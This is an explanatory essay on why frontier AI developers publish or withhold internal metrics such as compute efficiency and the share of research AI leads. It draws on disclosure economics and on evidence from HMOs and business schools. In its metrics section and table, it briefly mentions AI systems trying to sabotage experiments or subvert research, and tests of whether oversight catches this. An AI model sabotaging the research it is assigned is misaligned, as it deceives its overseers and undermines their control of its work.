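# Why AI companies publish or withhold figures on their own research capability

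## What internal figures do AI developers hold, and what do they reveal?

Frontier AI developers, the best known of which are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They record how unreleased models score on tests, how much computation a training run uses, how many people work on each project and, increasingly, how much of the work AI systems do. An internal metric is a figure that a developer collects about its own models, staff, computing or research process and that outsiders cannot measure directly. A developer makes a voluntary disclosure when it publishes an internal metric that no law or contract requires it to publish.

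Interest in these figures has grown with AI research automation, the use of AI systems for parts of AI research and development, from writing code to choosing experiments. If AI systems speed up the building of their successors, governments and the public may have less time to adapt, and the companies hold much of the evidence on whether this is happening. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) argues that the public needs more information while the world considers slowing AI development.

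*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, suggests that companies ahead of their rivals may report gains in how efficiently they use computing, while companies that are behind may hesitate to do so. Testing this requires a careful definition of "ahead".

### Leading and lagging

One common yardstick is a capability index, a single score that combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, for example, puts models on one scale so that people can compare them over time. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 when it was released on November 9, 2026. The previous high was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In late October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), also in *The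 Epoch Brief*, had listed Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as tied at 169, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon three points behind. Under Epoch's revised method, however, Astra had a 72% probability of being more capable than Opus 5.5.

A lag can also be measured in time. On the cybersecurity version of the index, Mantell and Stewart placed the best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) at 160. That is between the scores of OpenAI's March and April 2026 models, so the open-weight developers trailed by six or seven months.

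Which model leads depends on the measure. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that, at an earlier reading of the Epoch index, Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164 but trailed it on software engineering by 164 to 167. The lead also varied by measure for the next pair of models in November. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second on the testing firm's general index, but GPT-6.2 Astra led on building 3D scenes (1318 against 1271) and on robotics (79 against 75). It also came first on GDPx, a set of 206 difficult professional tasks in eleven fields. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that it scored 19.3%, compared with 16.4% for Fable 5.2 and 10.9% for Google's best model. They warned that safety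 filters, which block some tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, had lowered both leaders' scores.

A company can lead on one measure and lag on another in the same week, so a claim about "leaders" needs to name the measure. A model with a high index score may not do as well at ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch's office, and none met the standard Epoch sets for employees, including the two at the top of Epoch's index. All of these comparisons cover models that outsiders could access and test, and a ranking by internal metrics might look quite different.

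### Four kinds of internal metric

An eleven-week examination of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, made it clearer what data a developer holds. METR staff reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing data, and employee surveys, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Internal metrics cover roughly four subjects: model test scores, compute efficiency, the use of AI in research, and resources.

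Model test scores are the most familiar of these figures, because developers publish many of them at launch. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. Outsiders can run many of the same tests once a model is on sale, but they can't test models still in development or run private tests. Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch index, called AECI, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes as the main measurement behind METR's findings. An evaluator can use a series of such scores to calculate an acceleration factor, which is the current rate of model improvement divided by the rate in a stated earlier period. A factor of 2 means that a year of progress now matches two years at the earlier rate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D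 Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits much of the evidence its evaluators relied on most, because Anthropic redacted it.

Compute efficiency is how much computation a model needs to reach a fixed level of performance. It improves when the model needs less.

There are several competing measures of AI use in research. The crudest is the share of new code that AI writes, which is easy to count but is a poor guide to the rest of research, since choosing the right experiment may take no code. Staff surveys can cover more of the work. Chan and colleagues propose asking researchers by what percentage AI tools speed up a given task, how many hours a week the tools save, and how far the tools could replace a newly hired junior researcher. The answers are subjective, and people may overrate a new tool, then underrate it once they depend on it.

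A more elaborate measure is the share of research work that AI leads. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured this. The company sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Its model Claude investigated how staff carry out each type of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded the AI's part in it from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, the AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. Claude led about 26% of the work in August by this method. The figure depends on the sample of tasks, the boundaries between levels and the judgement of the company's own model, so another developer could not produce a comparable figure without copying the whole procedure.

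Resources are the inputs to research, chiefly computing and people. A developer can divide its computing among training new models, running experiments, evaluation, serving customers and running AI agents for its own staff. Chan and colleagues regard a shift towards that last use as a possible sign of automation. They read a fall in the number of researchers the same way, with the caution that headcount could stay high, or even rise, as long as some steps still need a person. They also suggest the capital share of research spending:

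capital share = (computing costs for research ÷ total research spending) × 100

A developer that spends $6 billion of a $10 billion research budget on computing has a capital share of 60%. The share would rise if AI systems replaced staff, but also if chips became more expensive or the company decided on a bigger training run.

Several metrics in the GovAI paper fit none of the four kinds because they concern oversight. Examples are how often AI-written work contains defects and how often an AI system tries to sabotage an experiment. These metrics reveal little about which company is ahead, so a company's reasons for withholding them have less to do with rivals.

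### Compute efficiency, worked through

Chan and colleagues define the efficiency metric as the yearly percentage reduction in the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. For example, if a company needed 10²⁵ arithmetic operations last year to train a model to a fixed benchmark score and needs 4 × 10²⁴ this year, the metric is 60%.

reduction = 1 − (4 × 10²⁴ ÷ 10²⁵) = 0.6, or 60%

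gain = 10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10²⁴) = 2.5

A company can describe the same result as a 60% cut in the operations needed or as a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency. A 50% cut is a twofold gain, a 90% cut is tenfold, and a 95% cut is twentyfold, so a small difference between high percentages can mean a large difference in progress. Gains also multiply, so two successive years at 2.5 make a 6.25-fold gain, or an 84% cut in total. If a 2.5-fold gain holds at full scale, a company that still uses 10²⁵ operations gets a result that would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ a year earlier.

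Measuring this properly means comparing models trained on different amounts of computation. Chan and colleagues point out that an accurate estimate could require training extra models that the company will never sell. Measurement is harder for outsiders, because they need to know how much computation went into each model. In 2024, many frontier developers stopped disclosing this for pre-training, the first and longest stage of training.

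The 2.5 figure could reflect a better algorithm, better data, or just a larger training scale, since some improvements raise efficiency more in larger training runs. The GovAI paper cites a 2025 comparison by Gundlach and co-authors of the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. The same invention can therefore produce a higher efficiency figure at a company with more chips. Even when a new algorithm does explain the gain, the figure is the same whether a person or an AI system devised it. A large gain is therefore weak evidence of AI research automation.

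The metric also doesn't measure the best achievable score. A company might keep reducing the cost of scoring 50% on a test while its top score stays at 75%.

A further difficulty, which the GovAI paper does not discuss, is that a yearly gain measures how fast a company is improving, not how efficient it is compared with others. Imagine a second company that needed 5 × 10²⁵ operations last year for the same score and needs 10²⁵ now. It has improved fivefold, double the gain of the first company, but it still uses two and a half times as much computation. If both companies publish only their yearly gains, the second looks like the leader. It would therefore have good reason to advertise its gain, while the more efficient company might prefer not to publish its 2.5-fold gain. Yearly gains show which company is leading only if "leading" means improving fastest. Otherwise, companies would also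 need to release the underlying amounts of computation.

### The claim and the sensitivity ratings

Sensitivity is how much harm a company expects from releasing a figure, through help to rivals, bad publicity or regulation. Chan and colleagues rate it for each of their fourteen metrics. In a two-sentence explanation of one rating, they write that leading companies may report efficiency gains as a sign of research strength, to advertise products or attract talent, while "lagging companies may hesitate to reveal their relative standing". They add that sensitivity falls further if the figure is an industry-wide total or average, published without the individual companies' figures.

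The paper does not count which developers have published efficiency figures or test whether pooling makes companies more willing to share them. This is a minor fault, since the paper's purpose is to propose things to measure, but it means the claim is only a plausible guess. The paper repeats the guess more firmly in its discussion of test scores, where it predicts that strong performers "will likely share results voluntarily" and that others could omit weak results or report them selectively.

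| Metric | Sensitivity | Main reason that Chan and colleagues give |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tasks | Low | Strong results help marketing and recruiting |
| Staff views on AI use and productivity | Low | Subjective, of limited use to competitors |
| Compute efficiency improvements | Low to moderate | Leaders may advertise them; laggards may hesitate |
| AI compared with humans and mixed teams | Low to moderate | Could undercut marketing or alarm the public |
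| Tests of whether oversight catches sabotage | Low to moderate | Detailed results could expose ways to attack |
| Misalignment evaluations | Low to moderate | Bad scores could reflect poorly on products |
| How researchers spend their time | Low to moderate | Shows what AI is automating; staff privacy |
| Capital share of research spending | Moderate | Shows the structure of spending, no techniques |
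| Defects in AI-generated work | Moderate to high | Could reveal weak oversight |
| Real attempts by AI to subvert research | Moderate to high | Could damage confidence and expose vulnerabilities |
| Headcount and researcher performance | Moderate to high | Salaries invite criticism; goals reveal strategy |
| Lists of what AI may do without approval | Moderate to high | Could reveal security practices |
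| AI use in high-stakes decisions | High | Reveals internal decision-making and strategy |
| Division of computing | High | Reveals resources and research productivity |

The ratings mix different kinds of harm. Figures on how a company divides its computing and uses AI in major decisions rate high because a competitor could learn from them. Defects and subversion attempts rate nearly as high because the news would embarrass a company whether it was ahead or behind. For compute efficiency, the authors mention only the embarrassment to a company that is behind, and do not consider that a leader's figure might help its rivals.

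This seems inconsistent with the last row of the table. Division of computing is rated high partly because it reveals research productivity, which compute efficiency also measures. One possible explanation for the different ratings is that an efficiency gain is a ratio, which does not show the amounts of computing involved. A 2.5-fold gain looks the same whether the company started from 10²⁵ operations or 10²⁶, so a rival cannot calculate the company's computing budget from it. The rival does learn that a gain of that size is possible.

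More detailed figures can also be more sensitive. Chan and colleagues expect that time-use data will become more sensitive as the categories get finer, and that a summary of what AI systems are allowed to do unsupervised will be safer to release than the full list. Similarly, a single yearly percentage for efficiency gains presumably reveals little, whereas a breakdown by training stage or technique would show competitors where to look for improvements.

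## Why would a leader publish and a laggard stay silent?

Chan and colleagues offer no model for their guess about leaders and laggards, but economists have studied the same problem since the early 1980s. The economists' starting argument, called unravelling, is that if people read silence as bad news, everyone except the worst performer will disclose. Lagging companies would then publish too, so more companies would publish than Chan and colleagues expect. Whether their guess is right depends on what prevents unravelling, and on whether it keeps leaders from publishing as well as laggards.

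### Unravelling

Sanford Grossman (*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, 1981) and Paul Milgrom (*Good News and Bad News*, 1981) reached the result independently. Jin (*Competition and Disclosure Incentives*, 2005) retells the logic for a single seller who can prove product quality at no cost. Suppose buyers assume that a silent seller's product is average. A seller with a better product then gains by proving it. Buyers understand this, so they conclude that a silent seller's product is no better than average and lower their estimate, which gives slightly weaker sellers a reason to disclose as well.

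Suppose companies' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.5. Every company above 0.5 discloses. The silent companies now average 0.25, so every company above 0.25 discloses, and the average for the rest falls to 0.125. This continues until only the worst company, at 0, has nothing to gain from disclosing.

For an AI developer, "quality" could be compute efficiency, an acceleration factor or any other internal metric on which a high score impresses outsiders. A laggard with a score of 0.2 would publish it even if it were embarrassing, because outsiders would otherwise assume the score was lower.

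### Adding a cost

Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) assumes that a company loses something by disclosing information. This loss may be a proprietary cost, the harm done when competitors learn something useful from the disclosure. A company then publishes only if the better impression it would make is worth more than the loss.

Let disclosure cost 0.1, in the same units as quality. A company of quality q gets q − 0.1 if it discloses. If it stays silent, outsiders value it at the average quality of all the silent companies. Call t the quality at which a company gains equally from either choice. Everyone below t is silent, and those companies average t/2, so:

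t − 0.1 = t/2, which gives t = 0.2

Companies above 0.2 disclose, and outsiders value a silent company at 0.1. A company at 0.3 loses 0.1 by disclosing and is left with 0.2, twice what it would get by staying silent. A company at 0.15 would be left with only 0.05, so it stays silent. Chan and colleagues expect this pattern. Silence is still bad news, but it no longer proves the worst result, since a silent company could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2.

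In this example the threshold is always twice the cost. At a cost of 0.25 half the companies stay silent, and at 0.5 nobody discloses. Richardson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, gives the general rule from Verrecchia's model that a higher fixed cost means a higher threshold. He also cites Verrecchia's 1990 result that the threshold falls as the information becomes more precise, because hiding a precise figure does a company more damage. By this reasoning, a developer can more safely withhold an imprecise measure, such as its staff's impressions of how much AI helps them, than a precise one.

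Christina Zhu points out in lecture slides on Verrecchia's model that proprietary cost could fall as information ages, which would lower the threshold for disclosure. A developer might then publish last year's efficiency gain but withhold this year's.

### When leaders have more to lose

Disclosure probably costs a leading AI company more than a laggard, because rivals have more to learn from the best company's figures than from those of a company they have already overtaken. Assuming the same cost for every company simplifies the algebra but leaves out this difference. *Voluntary Disclosure when Private Information and Proprietary Costs are Jointly Determined* (Verrecchia, Kim and Taylor, 2020) drops a similar simplification. In its model, a company that knows more than outsiders do also bears a higher cost when it discloses what it knows.

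Suppose companies above 0.8 are the leaders, and disclosure lowers their payoff by 0.6 but still lowers everyone else's by only 0.1. The best company, at 1.0, gets 0.4 if it discloses. Whether it discloses depends on how outsiders judge companies that stay silent.

If outsiders value a silent company at 0.1, even the weakest leader, at 0.8, does better by publishing, because it is left with 0.2 after the high cost of disclosure. All the leaders therefore publish. The silent companies are again those below 0.2, and they average 0.1, so outsiders have no reason to change that valuation.

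If outsiders value silence at more than 0.4, no leader discloses. The silent group now consists of the companies below some threshold t and all those above 0.8. The value of silence, s, is the average over both parts:

s = (t²/2 + 0.18) ÷ (t + 0.2)

Here t²/2 is the total for the low part and 0.18 the total for the high part (a width of 0.2 times an average of 0.9). Companies below 0.8 still pay 0.1, so t = s + 0.1. Substituting gives:

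t² + 0.2t − 0.4 = 0, so t ≈ 0.54 and s ≈ 0.44

To check this, suppose 54% of the companies average 0.27 and another 20% average 0.90. Together they average (0.54 × 0.27 + 0.20 × 0.90) / 0.74, or about 0.44. That is above 0.4, so the leaders are right to keep quiet and this outcome is stable too.

| | Outsiders value silence at 0.10 | Outsiders value silence at about 0.44 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that disclose | All above 0.20 | About 0.54 to 0.80 |
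| Share of companies that disclose | 80% | 26% |
| Silent companies | Laggards only | Laggards and all leaders |
| Best company's payoff from disclosing | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Best company's payoff from silence | 0.10 | 0.44 |

A third solution, in which outsiders value silence at about 0.24, is unstable. If they start at 0.25, the companies that choose silence average about 0.256, so the estimate rises until it settles at 0.44. If they start at 0.23, the silent companies average about 0.22, so the estimate falls to 0.10.

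The two stable outcomes have the same companies and costs, and differ only in what outsiders expect. An observer can't tell whether a developer is behind just because it says nothing about its efficiency. In the quieter outcome, about 27% of the silent companies are leaders, and the value of 0.44 blends two very different groups, leaders and laggards.

In the example, the quieter outcome gives the best company 0.44 instead of 0.40 and the worst 0.44 instead of 0.10. A company at 0.7 discloses and nets 0.6 in both cases. No company is worse off, because fewer of them bear the burden of disclosing. Outsiders who wanted the information lose, and the companies have little reason to help them move to the more open outcome.

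### Doubt about whether a figure exists

Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) explains silence without assuming that disclosure itself harms the company. Outsiders may not know whether a company has the information at all, and a company that lacks it usually can't prove that. A company with a bad figure can therefore stay silent, and outsiders can't tell it from a company with no figure.

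Suppose that disclosure is again free in the numerical example, and that 80% of companies have measured their quality. The other 20%, whose quality averages 0.5, are silent because they have no figure to publish. Companies with a figure disclose it if it is above the average quality outsiders infer from silence, which is about 0.31. If 95% of companies have a figure, that average drops to about 0.18, because a smaller share of the silent companies have nothing to publish.

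The excuse is plausible for AI developers, since compute efficiency is expensive to measure well. Chan and colleagues also recommend that companies start to track their metrics, which suggests that some do not yet do so. The excuse should weaken as measurement becomes routine. Once a company has published a figure, outsiders know that it can produce one, so a gap the next year looks worse.

### Do people read silence as bad news?

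All these models assume that outsiders draw the right conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game. One player, the sender, held private information and chose whether to reveal it. Another, the receiver, then acted on what the sender revealed or on the sender's silence. The researchers also asked both players what they expected the other to do.

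Senders disclosed good information and withheld bad information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would react were accurate on average and closely related to how much the senders withheld.

Suppose the cost in the numerical example is still 0.1 for every company, but half the audience takes silence to mean nothing and values a silent company at the overall average of 0.5. The threshold for disclosure then rises from 0.2 to about 0.47, so many more laggards benefit from staying silent. Naive outsiders who follow AI companies get little of the repeated feedback that improved guesses in laboratory experiments, because the true figure may never come out.

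Recent evidence on business schools is consistent with this. In *3 things your school should do to perform best across rankings*, Moos (2026) used data on where people sent their scores from the GMAT, an admissions test, to study how rankings and accreditations affect applicants' interest. According to Poets&Quants' *In the Rankings Game, B-Schools Can Lose by Gaining, Gain by Losing* (2026), prospective students could read a school's absence from a ranking as neutral, while an appearance could invite closer scrutiny. However, a school may be absent because it didn't qualify, so absence from a ranking is a weaker form of silence than a company's refusal to publish its own figure.

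### Laggards: the case of health insurers

Some of the best evidence on laggards comes from American health maintenance organisations (HMOs), which are insurers that restrict members to approved doctors. In the 1990s, HMOs could apply to the National Committee for Quality Assurance, an independent body, for accreditation or let it publish their scores on standard measures such as immunisation rates.

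In *Relationships Between Low Quality-of-Care Scores and HMO's Subsequent Public Disclosure* (2002), McCormick, Himmelstein and colleagues followed health plans that published their quality-of-care scores. Of the 329 plans that published in 1997, 161 stopped the following year, and of the 292 that published in 1998, 67 stopped the year after. After adjusting for plan type and data collection method, the odds of withdrawing were 3.6 times as high for plans in the lowest-scoring third as for those in the highest third in the first year, and 5.7 times as high in the second.

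In 1997 the average rate of completed immunisations among 13-year-olds was 74.7% in the best third of plans and 32.4% in the worst. McCormick and colleagues found that just over half of the plans that stopped publishing still sent their scores to the committee privately, so the cost of collecting data does not explain most of the withdrawals. The researchers had no direct evidence of executives' motives, and they used the previous year's scores because outsiders could not see the current ones. They argue that this probably made the link between low scores and withdrawal look weaker than it was, because a plan that had improved would be more likely to keep publishing.

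This is good evidence for the half of the guess about laggards. It also shows that a great many companies could tolerate staying silent, at least for a while. Jin found the same in a larger set of records covering 901 HMOs from 1991 to 1998. Only 36% of the plans operating at the end of that period had sought accreditation, though those plans covered 69% of patients. Applying cost $10,000, plus $20,000 to $90,000 in preparation. But there was no fee to take part in the published scores, and still only 24% to 32% of plans did so in any year.

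Jin focused mainly on competition. In the simplest unravelling theory, the number of rivals a company has does not affect whether it discloses. Jin found that each additional competitor made a plan about 10% less likely to make its first application at a given time. Counties with more plans had the earliest disclosures and were more likely to have at least one plan disclose, but they were less likely to have every plan disclose.

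Jin's explanation is that plans used disclosure to stand out. More than 60% of applicants received full accreditation, so it did little to distinguish one accredited plan from another. Once some plans in a crowded market had it, the others gained less by getting it too. Plans with very few competitors showed a weak tendency to make the same choice as their rivals. Few companies work at the frontier of AI, so this would suggest that one company's publication prompts others to publish. The comparison is loose, however, and Jin warns that her results are correlations and that plans that disclosed may have preferred to enter markets with few rivals.

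### Leaders: countersignalling

Proprietary cost is one reason for a leader to keep quiet. In *Too cool for school*, Feltovich, Harbaugh and To (2002) give another, which they call countersignalling: the best performers skip a signal that average performers send, and so show they are confident that other information will reflect well on them.

Their example is a job interview. Applicants have a productivity of 400 (low), 700 (medium) or 900 (high), and low and high applicants are equally common. Medium and high applicants have good school grades and can mention them for free. Low applicants would have to lie, which costs them at least 300. The interviewer will also hear from a former employer, who always praises high applicants, never praises low ones, and praises medium ones half the time.

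Suppose the interviewer believes that only medium applicants mention their grades, and so values anyone who mentions them at 700. A medium applicant who stays quiet is equally likely to be taken for high or low, which is worth (400 + 900) ÷ 2 = 650 on average, so mentioning grades is better. A high applicant does better by staying quiet, because the reference will be good and the interviewer will value the applicant at 900. Low applicants have nothing to gain by lying. As the interviewer expects, medium applicants therefore mention their grades, while high and low applicants stay quiet.

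Countersignalling can work even if the reference is sometimes wrong. If it is wrong a quarter of the time for both high and low applicants, a high applicant gets 712.5 by staying quiet and 700 by speaking. With these numbers, countersignalling fails if the reference is right less than about 72% of the time.

Feltovich and colleagues tested whether people would behave like this. In 1995 they ran eight sessions, mostly with undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh, in which students drew a skill level and chose a good or a bad grade. The extra information came from a test, which in four sessions was a coin toss for everyone, so highly skilled students had every reason to choose good grades. In the other four sessions, highly skilled students always passed and low-skilled students always failed, so theory predicted that the highly skilled would choose bad grades, even though a good grade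 earned them a small bonus.

Students behaved almost the same way in both conditions at first. By the last round, 11 of 12 highly skilled students chose a good grade where the test was uninformative, compared with 7 of 16 where it was informative. Theory predicted that none of those 16 would choose a good grade, so people learned to countersignal slowly and incompletely. Because a computer played the employers and set pay based on the students' actual choices, the experiment tested whether people countersignal but not whether an audience would understand them.

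Countersignalling requires the audience to have information about the sender that the sender can't see when deciding whether to signal. For an AI company, this might be the result of a customer's private trial of its model, or what a job candidate has heard from friends who work there. A published benchmark score doesn't count, because the developer knows it too.

Public scores can give leaders a simpler reason to stay silent. If outsiders in the numerical example already know which companies are above 0.8, they value a silent leader at 0.9, the average for that group, and even at a cost of 0.1 no leader would gain by publishing. Outsiders judge the other silent companies separately, so every company between 0.2 and 0.8 publishes. The result looks like countersignalling, but the leaders aren't staying silent to show confidence.

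### Business schools

Under either explanation, companies in the middle would publish most. Luca and Smith (2014), in *Strategic Disclosure*, found this pattern among 240 American business schools. In spring 2012 they checked each school's home page and main programme pages for any mention of a ranking, and compared the results with its overall *U.S. News* ranking. The percentages below follow from their regression estimates.

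| Place in the *U.S. News* ranking | Schools mentioning a ranking by one of five major publishers | Schools mentioning any ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 9% | 9% |
| 11–25 | 20% | 40% |
| 26–50 | 75% | 88% |
| 51–75 | 66% | 76% |
| 76–116 | 45% | 67% |
| Not in the overall ranking | 41% | 66% |

In the top group, 9% amounts to a single school. Space on a web page costs almost nothing, so Luca and Smith attribute the top schools' silence to countersignalling, in which a school such as Stanford leaves out its ranking because applicants already know it is good. As a further test, they counted how often *The New York Times* had mentioned each business school, and found that schools with more coverage were less likely to display a ranking. They describe the effect as a fall of 4.1 percentage points for each 1% of extra coverage, but this misreads their estimate, which uses the logarithm of coverage.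 The effect is modest, since doubling a school's coverage goes with a fall of about three percentage points in the probability that it displays a ranking.

Schools also chose which facts to display. The *Princeton Review*, a guide publisher, lists about 300 good programmes without ranking them. None of the top 50 schools mentioned being on the list, while 30% of the schools outside the *U.S. News* ranking did. Of the schools that mentioned any ranking, 72% left out some detail or made it vague, for example by advertising themselves as "top 20" when they ranked twentieth.

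These results are evidence against a simple rule that leaders advertise and laggards hide. They don't show that leading AI companies will behave like Stanford. Anyone can look up a business school's rank, so a top school loses nothing by leaving it off its home page. But when an AI developer withholds an internal metric, outsiders usually have no other way to learn it. The health plans' scores were more like internal metrics in this respect, and the best-performing plans were the least likely to stop publishing. However, that finding compares thirds of the plans, so it could miss unusual behaviour by a few at the very top.

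### Where AI developers differ from the models

Unravelling requires that a company can stay silent or tell the truth, but can't get away with lying. Business school rankings meet this condition, but internal metrics mostly don't. If a developer at 0.1 can claim 0.9 without penalty, outsiders should ignore any claim of 0.9, and an honest developer at 0.9 gains nothing by publishing. In the job interview, grades were informative only because lying cost low applicants at least 300. Outsiders should likewise trust a developer's efficiency figure only to the extent that someone could expose a false one and penalize the company for it.

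The models also assume a single scale, but AI developers choose their own definitions. One could report the share of research that AI leads and another the share of code that AI writes, and both could claim to be ahead. In the business school rankings, five publishers placed 15 different schools in the "top ten" between them, and Luca and Smith expect more selective disclosure wherever rankings disagree. Companies have even more freedom to choose with internal metrics, because they pick the measure after seeing their own results. If an average company scored independently on four measures and published only its best result, that result would average 0.8.

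According to Jin, the simple theory assumes, among other things, that buyers know how quality is distributed and that every buyer knows disclosure is possible. Few people know what a normal yearly efficiency gain is, or which developers have calculated one, so they may not notice that a company has said nothing. The first company to publish has to explain the measure, and its rivals benefit from the explanation. Jin describes how this kind of spillover can leave every company waiting for another to go first.

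Finally, the theory assumes that everyone agrees on which figures are good news. Jung (2010), in *Incentives for Voluntary Disclosure of Quality Information in HMO Markets*, shows how this assumption can fail even for a plain measure of quality. A health plan with excellent scores may hide them if they would attract people with expensive illnesses. Jung found that unravelling did lead HMOs to disclose, but that disclosure remained incomplete. AI developers have several audiences, including investors, recruits, regulators and the public, and a high level of AI research automation may please some and alarm others. A company that leads on automation may therefore stay silent about it, just as a laggard on efficiency stays silent about efficiency, because it expects the audiences that matter most to it to think worse of it.

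## Who are the figures meant to impress?

Companies that publish internal metrics seldom say whom they hope to impress. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, does give a reason for publishing. It says that outsiders need direct evidence from inside the companies because public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development. Commentators infer most other motives from who stands to gain. Recruits, customers, investors and policymakers may all respond to these figures, but the evidence that companies publish with them in mind is much stronger for some than for others.

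### Recruits

Chan and colleagues name recruitment as one reason for a leading company to advertise efficiency gains. Besides pay, researchers look for strong colleagues, plenty of computing power and the right to publish. A large efficiency gain suggests that the colleagues are good, and it lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips. A candidate would learn more from the amount of computing power per researcher. But to publish that figure, a company would have to reveal both its headcount and how it divides its computing power, and Chan and colleagues rate both as more sensitive than efficiency.

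Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) is well-known evidence that scientists will give up pay for the right to publish. Stern surveyed biologists with doctorates about their job offers and compared the offers each person received. Among one scientist's offers, those from companies that allowed more publishing tended to pay less. Comparing different scientists can hide this trade-off, because more able scientists tend to get offers with both higher pay and more freedom.

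A scientist who publishes a paper gains a reputation to take to the next employer. This applies only loosely to internal metrics such as an efficiency percentage, which mostly benefit the company. Such a figure might still attract recruits if it came in a signed technical paper or suggested that the company was open in general.

There is less evidence from AI companies. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an online essay from 2025, collects accounts from current and former staff. It cites a *Financial Times* report that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" generative AI papers and required researchers to persuade several colleagues before publishing. Calvin French-Owen, who had worked at OpenAI, wrote that most of its safety work goes unpublished. A lead researcher at Anthropic said staff were "generally very free to publish things" but had to weigh the effort.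 The essay draws on only a handful of conversations and reports, mostly about safety research. If AI researchers valued publishing as Stern's biologists did, DeepMind's stricter rules should have made hiring harder or more expensive, but the essay has no evidence on that. It also doesn't describe anyone who chose an employer because of a published metric.

A published percentage may also add little to what job candidates hear from friends in the industry. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff told the essay's author that breakthroughs tend to spread informally.

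A high figure for AI research automation could even put recruits off. Anthropic's essay quotes an employee who wrote that on days when everything works well, "I can't help but think nothing I do matters". The essay argues that, for now, people are better than AI at choosing problems and judging results. That division of work might appeal to a senior researcher who wants to direct many AI agents, but a new graduate might wonder how long the job will last.

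### Customers

Anthropic's engineers use Claude Code, the coding agent the company sells, so when Anthropic reports how much of its code Claude writes, it also advertises the product. The claim is persuasive because a company that builds its most valuable software with a tool presumably trusts it.

Coding is also a large part of Anthropic's business, which gives the company good reason to talk about code. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst note written before the share sale, put Claude Code's annual recurring revenue at $2.5 billion and its share of the enterprise coding market at 54%. It treated the company's in-house use of the tool as strong validation. Rijo's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (2026) reports that business users who do not write code spend less than $75 a month on average.

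Customers have less reason to care about compute efficiency in training. They benefit if it leads to lower prices or better models, but a figure for their own costs is more direct evidence of that benefit. For example, Rijo reports from the same filing that Claude Opus 5.5 reduced customers' cost per task by 40% compared with Opus 5.

Other people can turn a research figure into a sales pitch without the company's help. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) traces a viral post that misreported the share of code written by Claude as the share of engineers who had "moved to agents", then asked readers whether their own organisations were three months or three years behind. State of AI, which itself promotes a content company, points out that Anthropic is an odd comparison for an ordinary business because it builds the model, runs it on its own infrastructure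 and employs the people who trained it.

Customers can learn more from trying the product for a few weeks than from the developer's figure. The figure probably does more to persuade them to start a trial than to sign a contract.

Advertising law limits what companies can say, though it may not cover claims about their own research capability. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, launched a set of cases against deceptive AI businesses in September 2024. Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, found that scrutiny of misleading AI claims had since intensified, including from the industry's own watchdogs. But a company that describes how it writes its own code isn't promising customers any particular results, so a customer who gets poor results would struggle to show that the description was false.

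### Investors

Investors want to know whether a company's lead will last. PitchBook estimated that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to 12 months, so a record score is a poor guide to profits in five years. Evidence that a company is improving faster than its rivals, or that its models help build better ones, would be more useful.

When Anthropic sold shares to the public, it told investors that each version of Claude helps to build the next, a process it calls "closing the loop", according to *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026). It credited this loop with improving its "compute multipliers", advances that let it train and run models with fewer resources, and counted it among the biggest structural advantages in frontier AI. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads this as the core of the business plan, since the company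 also warned that it would lose to rivals if it failed to close the loop. This is the best evidence that developers use such figures to attract investors, because Anthropic put them in a document written for that purpose.

Anthropic filed the document, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26 with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. On November 18, Anthropic (2026) priced the shares at $83 each. It sold about 956 million of them itself, raising roughly $79 billion before fees.

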